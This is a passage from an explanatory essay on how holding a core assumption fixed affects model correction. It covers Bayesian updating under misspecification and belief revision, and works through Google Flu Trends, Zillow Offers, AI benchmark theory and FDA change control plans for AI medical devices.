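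Evidence can overturn an assumption that is almost certain, but not one that is treated as certain. Suppose T starts with a probability of 0.999 and the model fails a series of independent tests, each with newly checked labels that are 95% likely to be right. Each failure multiplies the odds on T by 0.0345 ÷ 0.5, or 0.069. The probability of T falls to 0.986 after one failure, 0.83 after two and 0.25 after three. If it starts at 1, it stays at 1 however many tests the model fails.

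The developers who fixed T at 1 could still notice that something was wrong. By their own figures, a failure with newly checked labels had a 3.45% chance, and three in a row had a chance of about 1 in 24,000. Updating the probabilities would not alert them to this, because it only redistributes probability among the remaining explanations, even when all of them predicted the result badly. Someone has to check separately how unlikely the failures were under those explanations.

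### Updating when every available model is false

If T is false and its probability is fixed at 1, every combination the developers can consider is false, because all of them include T. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when every model under consideration is false, Bayesian updating under certain conditions confines the probability to a particular set of models as the data accumulate. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes these models as the best available approximations to the truth.

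"Best" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x)),

where p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x, q(x) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. D is the average extra logarithmic loss that comes from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. A textbook chapter in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the result with someone who considers only two distributions, both false, and becomes certain of the one with the smaller divergence.

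Suppose 30% of a group of patients develop sepsis. One model predicts a rate of 20% and the other predicts 50%, and each starts with a probability of one half. The divergence is 0.028 for the first model and 0.082 for the second. The odds favour the 20% model by about 224 to 1 after 100 patients with 30 cases of sepsis, and by about 50,000 to 1 after 200 patients with 60 cases.

Yet the 20% model is wrong. It predicts 200 cases among 1,000 patients, give or take about 13, but there will be about 300. A simple calibration check would reject the model, even though updating makes it look almost certain. So when a fixed assumption is false, the probabilities still change as data arrive, but they can end up near certainty in another false claim.

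The probabilities may not settle at all if two false models are equally good. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers one model that puts the rate at 20% and another that puts it at 80%. If the true rate is 50%, neither is better. But 45 cases among the first 100 patients would favour the 20% model by about a million to one, and 55 cases would favour the 80% model by as much. A result at least that lopsided happens 37% of the time. Data from more patients may then favour the other model, and Berk showed that in general the probabilities need not converge. The 2014 paper also cites a classification problem with infinitely many models in which most of the probability stays on bad models for ever, though the particular model keeps changing.

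Adding more models does not solve the problem unless one of them is closer to the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, posterior probability concentrates near the available models closest to the truth, even when the models cannot be described with a finite list of parameters.

The closest model may also be a poor choice for the purpose. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) points out that the divergence is very sensitive to outliers and contaminated data. Suppose 1% of patient records contain a corrupted entry, and 30% of the other patients have sepsis. One model correctly puts sepsis at 30% but gives a corrupted entry a probability of one in ten million. A second model gives a corrupted entry the correct 1% probability but puts sepsis at 50%. The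 first model's divergence is 0.105 and the second's is 0.081, so updating will favour the second model, which is wrong about sepsis.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend stepping outside the updating process to check a fitted model against data. They describe a model of how income affected voting in US elections. It let some states lean more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Within the calculation, that assumption had a probability of 1, and no survey answer could lower it. But when the researchers plotted the model's predictions beside the survey data, they saw that the two didn't match. They let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the new model also failed this kind of check, and they expanded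 it again.

They distinguish the statistician from an imaginary "Bayesian agent" that can learn only by updating and, unlike the statistician, is certain that one of its models is exactly true. The agent therefore can't correct an assumption that has a probability of 1, but a statistician who is willing to look at the graphs can.

### Protected beliefs without probabilities

Logicians have studied the same problem without numbers. In the standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, a person who accepts a report that contradicts their beliefs gives up enough of the old beliefs to make the rest consistent with it. Which ones they give up depends on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the person is to lose them. A team whose core assumption is more entrenched than its trust in the labels will give up that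 trust first. But if the team accepts a report that directly contradicts the core assumption, it will give up the assumption, however entrenched it is, since only logical truths are safe from every report.

Makinson's screened revision (1997) adds a set of protected beliefs that the person will not give up. If a report is consistent with these beliefs, the person accepts it and revises only unprotected beliefs. If it contradicts them, the person rejects it and changes nothing.

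Suppose a sepsis team protects T. It also believes that the labels are right, and that the model will succeed if T is true and the labels are right. The model then fails. The report of the failure is consistent with T, so the team accepts it and gives up its belief in the labels. Doctors then report that the labels are right. This is also consistent with T alone, so the team has to accept it. But it can't then keep both the report of the failure and the belief that the model will succeed if T is true and the labels are right. It has to decide either that the failure didn't happen or that success required something else, so it looks for another auxiliary assumption to blame. If someone then reports that the records hold no early sign, the team ignores the report because it contradicts T.

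The probability calculation has a similar gap. If T has a probability of 1, a report that contradicts T has a probability of 0, so updating on it with Bayes's theorem would require dividing by zero. The theorem gives no answer, whereas under screened revision the team ignores the report. This is safe if the protected beliefs are true, but if they are false, the team discards the most informative reports.

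### Why diagnosis needs something held still

A team that held nothing fixed would also learn very little. Suppose a model correctly flags 12 of every 1,000 patients as having sepsis. From the alerts alone, the developers can't tell whether 2% of patients have sepsis and the model catches 60% of them, or 3% have it and the model catches 40%. If doctors review a sample of charts and find that 2% of patients have sepsis, the developers can hold that figure fixed and work out that the model catches 60%.

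The drawback is that any error in the fixed figure carries over into the answer. If the doctors overlooked a third of the cases, the true rate was 3% and the model catches only 40%. To guard against this, the developers could later run the model on patients whom a laboratory had independently confirmed to have sepsis, measure the share it catches, and hold that share fixed while they check the doctors' figure.

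According to Verhaegh, Sober makes a related distinction between the hypothesis under test and the auxiliary assumptions used to test it. In his tuberculosis example, a test result is evidence mainly about the patient, and measuring the test's reliability requires a different experiment.

Lakatos likewise thought that people have to separate what they are questioning at any given time from what they are taking for granted. When two theories conflict, he recommended replacing first one, then the other, then perhaps both, and keeping whichever combination leads to the most successful new predictions. He also quoted Karl Popper, who otherwise urged scientists to try to refute their theories, as saying that some stubbornness is useful because people who give up a theory at the first difficulty never find out how strong it is.

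### When fixing an assumption does block correction

The argument fails when developers hold an assumption fixed in one test but question it in another. Teams can easily neglect that second step. Each engineer may reasonably take the records for granted while testing the labels, the software or the threshold. If everyone does so in every test, the team never questions the records, even though nobody decided to exempt them. A list of the assumptions held fixed in each test would reveal this.

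When a team protects a core assumption by policy, the argument succeeds only if the policy sets no condition for questioning the assumption or nobody applies that condition. A rule such as "We will question the records after three repairs in a row have produced no successful new prediction" can lead to correction. "We will question the records when there is good reason to" probably won't, because each failure will have some other possible explanation.

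The argument is correct for a calculation that gives the core assumption a probability of 1. Whether it also holds for the deployed system depends on whether anyone checks how well the model fits the data. Gelman and Shalizi corrected such an assumption because they made that check. When software updates its own model every night and deploys the new version immediately, nobody checks the fit, so the assumption would stay until an engineer intervened.

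A lock is the hardest to overcome, because even someone who has found the fault may be unable to correct it. For example, a contract might let a hospital adjust a sepsis model's alert threshold but not its inputs. Even if the hospital's doctors prove that the inputs contain no early sign of sepsis, they can only move the threshold or turn the model off. Turning it off would at least end the harm, so a lock that also forbids shutting it down is much more dangerous.

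In all these cases, the core assumption must also be false in a way that the auxiliaries cannot make up for. A lock on a true assumption can help by preventing hurried staff from replacing a tested part with an untested one. A lock with regular reviews delays correction but does not prevent it. Suppose a fault arises at a random time and causes two missed cases of sepsis a week. If only a yearly review can remove it, it will cause an average of 52 missed cases before the review. With a review every three months, the average will be 13.

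## What happened when developers kept a core assumption

Google revised Flu Trends, its system for estimating flu from web searches, in 2009 and 2013 but kept the system's core assumption. Zillow, a US property website, gave up the core assumption of its home-buying business within weeks of pausing purchases. Both companies left enough figures to compare what they kept with what they changed, though neither was running an experiment.

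### Google Flu Trends

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collect reports from US doctors on what share of visits are for flu-like illness, and publish the figures one to three weeks later. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the same share sooner. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe how the developers started from weekly counts of the 50 million most common US searches. They picked about 40 that had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures, and fitted

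log-odds of a flu-like visit = β + w × log-odds of a flu-related search.

The core assumption was that searches alone could track flu through a season. According to *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), Google trained the model on CDC data once a year, then left it alone until the season was over. Each revision kept the assumption, and in that sense research policy fixed it, though Google never declared it closed to question.

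Google's flu model first failed during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. From late March to early August, its estimates had a correlation of 0.29 with the CDC's figures, down from 0.91 over the previous five and a half years. Searches about bronchitis, pneumonia and other complications made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected. In September, Google released a new model that used about 160 search queries, most about flu itself. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, write that it used "the same basic methodology".

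The new model's correlation for those first months was 0.95, but this is weak evidence because the developers had trained it on the same months. The second wave, from August to December, is a better test because most of it came after the training data ended. Google's new model kept the old one's core assumption, and its typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old model.

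The repair didn't last. Between August 2011 and September 2013, Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates were more than 50% above the CDC's figures in the 2011–12 season and, at one point in 2012–13, more than double them. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Flu Trends also put the 2012–13 peak three weeks late. In 2014, outside researchers found that three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Flu Trends did. The average error was 0.49 points for Flu Trends, 0.31 for a model based on the late CDC figures and 0.23 for a combination of the two. The search data was therefore still useful, and Google could have made better use of it by adding the CDC figures.

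The outside researchers suspected that changes to Google's search engine had caused the errors. In June 2011 it had begun suggesting related searches, and by February 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends. If the researchers were right, Google had caused a concept shift by improving its own product. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Google had not published the search terms Flu Trends used. Many people instead blamed alarming news coverage, which might have led healthy people to search for flu. That could explain part of one bad season but hardly two years of overestimates, and Flu Trends had not made similar errors during earlier flu scares.

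Stefansen writes that Google retrained the model for 2013–14 "still using the original method". The 2014–15 US model was the first to take in CDC data during the season. *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) reports that one of the critics called the change "great" but still wanted to see some of the search terms.

In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining the public site and give its search data to research groups, including one at the CDC. Google said the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*. Whatever the reason, Google had already dropped the core assumption in the United States, so the closure is not further evidence against that assumption.

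### How much of the error came from the core assumption

A successor called ARGO combined searches with official data. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, write it as

yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ + error,

where yₜ is the log-odds of a flu-like visit in week t, the first sum covers the previous 52 weeks of CDC figures, and the second covers 100 search terms. The researchers refitted the model every week on the latest two years of data. Those 104 weeks are too few to estimate 153 numbers reliably, so the fitting procedure penalises large weights and sets many to zero. On average, 14 search terms kept a weight.

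Yang and colleagues applied ARGO and several other methods to past data. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error divided by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure. A value above 1 means the method did worse than repeating that figure.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Searches, reweighted every week | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
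| CDC figures for the last three weeks | 0.96 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Over the whole period, Flu Trends' mean squared error was about 13 times ARGO's (95% confidence interval 5 to 92). ARGO's error was also less than half that of the model that used only three weeks of CDC figures. Ning, Yang and Kou later reported in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (2019) that a regional version of ARGO had 30% less error than the best alternative they tested.

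The method in the table's second row, which Santillana had published with other colleagues in 2014, used only searches as inputs but learned new weights for them each week. It lowered the error from 2.22 to 0.92, about four-fifths of the total improvement, and ARGO's use of past flu levels accounts for most of the rest. Google's larger mistake was therefore probably leaving the weights unchanged for a whole season. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the weights, because the 2014 method also gave each search its own weight, while Flu Trends added all its searches together. The 2014 method also needed fresh CDC figures, although only for training.

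Better search-only models came close to saving the original assumption. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) worked with Google's Flu Trends team to compare the old model with newer ones. They tested each model on the five flu seasons from 2008 to 2013, training it on data from earlier seasons. Giving each search its own weight cut the average error from about 20% to 12%, and a more flexible model reached 11%. They also found that the old model went wrong in the winter of 2011–12 because searches for "rsv", a different respiratory virus, made up 24.5% of its signal, while "flu symptoms" made up only 17.5%.

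But even their best search-only model partly tracked winter rather than flu. During eight weeks of the 2012–13 season, its most influential group of searches was about injuries to professional basketball players, who play in winter. A model like that could easily miss another pandemic that began in spring.

In *Compressing Search with Language Models*, Mulc and Steele (2024) of Google used a language model to summarise about two million search terms related to colds and flu. They trained their model on data from 2019 to 2022, then used it to estimate the 2022–23 season from searches alone, with an average error of about 5.5%. The result is impressive but covers only one season, and the original Flu Trends also looked good until 2009. Mulc and Steele recommend caution and further testing for the same reason.

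Whether Google's core assumption was false therefore depends on how precisely someone states it. Searches may well contain enough information to track flu in most seasons, but the combined volume of a few dozen or even a few hundred search terms, left unadjusted for a season, did not track it reliably.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow Offers bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. Its core assumption was that Zillow could forecast prices several months ahead accurately enough to do this on a large scale. In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021), the company blamed a renovation backlog and limited capacity, which involve auxiliary assumptions about operations. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow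 Offers.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). The write-down averages about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. Zillow was trying to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the error was roughly 8%.

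If the whole market does worse than forecast, every home loses value together, so buying more homes does not reduce the error. If Zillow's forecasts had instead been wrong by 10% for each home independently, the errors would have largely cancelled out, leaving an average error of about 0.1% across 9,680 homes. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that the unpredictability of prices "far exceeds what we anticipated" and that growing the business would make earnings and the balance sheet too volatile. He added that the business served only a small portion of Zillow's customers. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also lists the amount of capital required as a reason for the closure.

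The first explanation was also partly right. Zillow Group says that limits on renovation and resale pushed sales into the next quarter and left revenue below its forecast. Delays also make forecasting harder, because a home that takes six months to sell needs a forecast twice as far ahead as one that sells in three. Zillow might have bought fewer homes, sold them faster and kept its core assumption.

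It might also have paid less for each home. Suppose the errors in its market forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4%, and it allows itself a 5% margin. It then loses money on about 11% of its batches of homes. If the standard deviation is really 8%, it loses money on about 27%. It would need a 10% margin to get back to 11%, and fewer owners would accept its offers.

The results of firms that kept buying homes after Zillow stopped give little reason to think Zillow left too early. Opendoor, its largest rival, reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for 2022, when rising interest rates cooled the housing market. Redfin closed its own home-buying business that November. If Zillow had kept buying, it would have faced the same market with thousands more homes to sell. These losses don't show that nobody can forecast prices, since 2022 was an unusually hard year and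 a firm can lose money for other reasons, but Zillow could stop buying without settling that question.

### Benchmarks and the theories behind them

Zillow could check its forecasts against home sales, which its own software could not influence much. Developers who measure an AI system's abilities with a benchmark may have no such check. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it tests. For example, scoring a system on held-out cases assumes that learning means doing better on cases like those in training. Developers then build systems that score well and treat the score as proof of the ability, until the test in effect defines the ability. When a system fails elsewhere, they add data, refine the design or train longer without revising the theory.

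In this argument, the habits of a whole field keep the theory fixed, and few people may notice it. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from the usual complaint that developers game a proxy, which assumes the goal stays the same. In his account, the goal changes too, so nobody can see the gap between the score and the original goal.

Kalaitzidis's example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems that keep learning after deployment. They would test such a system partly by comparing how many attempts it and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass without learning in the way they describe. Suppose two systems each master a new game in 20 attempts, one by adjusting to the results of its moves and the other because its training included many similar games. To tell them apart, Kalaitzidis would interrupt the feedback partway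 through. The system that depends on feedback should stop improving, while the other should keep improving.

This is a good objection to that test, but much weaker evidence for the claim about how developers respond to failure, because Kalaitzidis audits one proposal and runs no experiment. He accepts that his method produces candidate tests that still need to be tried. He also says it would count against the method if ordinary benchmarks predicted performance in new conditions at least as well as his tests do.

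The benchmarks that researchers have withdrawn or redesigned give Kalaitzidis's claim mixed support. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers, but recommended a newer benchmark. The researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set followed the original procedure as closely as they could. In both cases, people replaced the test items and largely kept the theory, as he would expect.

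Kamran and colleagues, the sepsis researchers at Michigan, did change the theory of what a good model does, from identifying patients with sepsis to identifying them in time to help. When they counted only the predictions made before doctors acted, Epic's first model did no better than chance. They could make this change because the records showed when doctors had acted and everyone agreed that a warning should come before treatment. Researchers have no equally clear standard for "autonomous learning", so Kalaitzidis's argument is more plausible there than in medicine.

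### Planned changes to medical devices

A regulator can decide in advance which assumptions a developer may revise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and some later changes need a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions.

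In its current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 version, which it replaced, divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that meets the law. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the final version also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

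Changes outside a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) still need FDA review, as Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The manufacturer can revise an assumption the plan doesn't cover by making a new submission or asking the FDA to authorise a different plan. A hospital that finds a fault can report it but can't change the plan.

Suppose a manufacturer's plan lets it retrain a sepsis model on newer records every three months, much as hospitals adapt Epic's second model to their own patients. The plan requires an AUROC of at least 0.80 on fresh cases and does not allow a new label. If the label is based on when doctors ordered antibiotics, the model could pass all 20 tests in five years while learning to predict what doctors already know, because every test would use the same wrong label. Changing the label would require a new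 submission, which would give the manufacturer a reason to put it off.

The plan could avoid this by testing each update against doctors' chart reviews. It could also require the manufacturer to stop retraining and reconsider the label after two failures. Conditions like these would make it easier to question the core assumption, while a plan without them mainly makes it easier to change the others.

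The rules for newer systems are less settled. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, which sets no policy. Its topics include how to monitor a device built on a general-purpose model. If another company supplies and updates that model, an update could change something the device manufacturer's plan had treated as fixed.

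### Comparing the cases

| Case | Exit condition | Independent measure | Who outside could reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | None in Google's accounts of the system | CDC figures, weeks later | Researchers, who could compare the estimates but not see the search terms |
| Zillow Offers | None in the closure announcement | Sale prices, months later | Investors, who saw the losses each quarter |
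| SWE-bench Verified | None before OpenAI's audit | Engineers' review of the tests | Anyone able to check the problems or write new ones |
| Change control plan | Whatever limits the plan includes | Depends on what the plan tests against | The FDA |

Google and Zillow both had an independent measure of the outcome, yet Google took more than three years from the start of its overestimates in 2011 to add official data during the flu season. One likely reason is that Flu Trends was a free service whose mistakes mainly embarrassed Google, whereas Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money in a single quarter. Two companies that differed in so many other ways are too few to establish this.

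Google would have benefited from a simple rule for when to give up its core assumption. Lakatos would have scientists consider dropping a core when it stops predicting new facts, but developers of a deployed system can use a more practical test. Google could have promised to add official data if Flu Trends did worse over a season than repeating the previous week's CDC figure. By Yang and colleagues' measure, Flu Trends' error was 1.11 times that of this simple method in 2010–11 and 3.02 times in 2011–12. The first gap was small enough to dispute, but the second would have required Google to act by the summer of 2012, before the season that made Flu Trends notorious. Such a rule is easy to choose with hindsight, but comparing a forecast with last week's figure is a standard check that Google could have adopted in 2008.

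Outsiders could detect the error in Flu Trends more easily than they could explain it. The CDC's figures were public, so anyone could see that the estimates were too high. To test whether changes to the search engine had caused the error, researchers would have needed the search terms and their weekly counts. The FDA has an advantage over Google's critics because it can ask for that kind of evidence before it authorises a plan. But the evidence will help only if it includes a measure of patients' health that doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.
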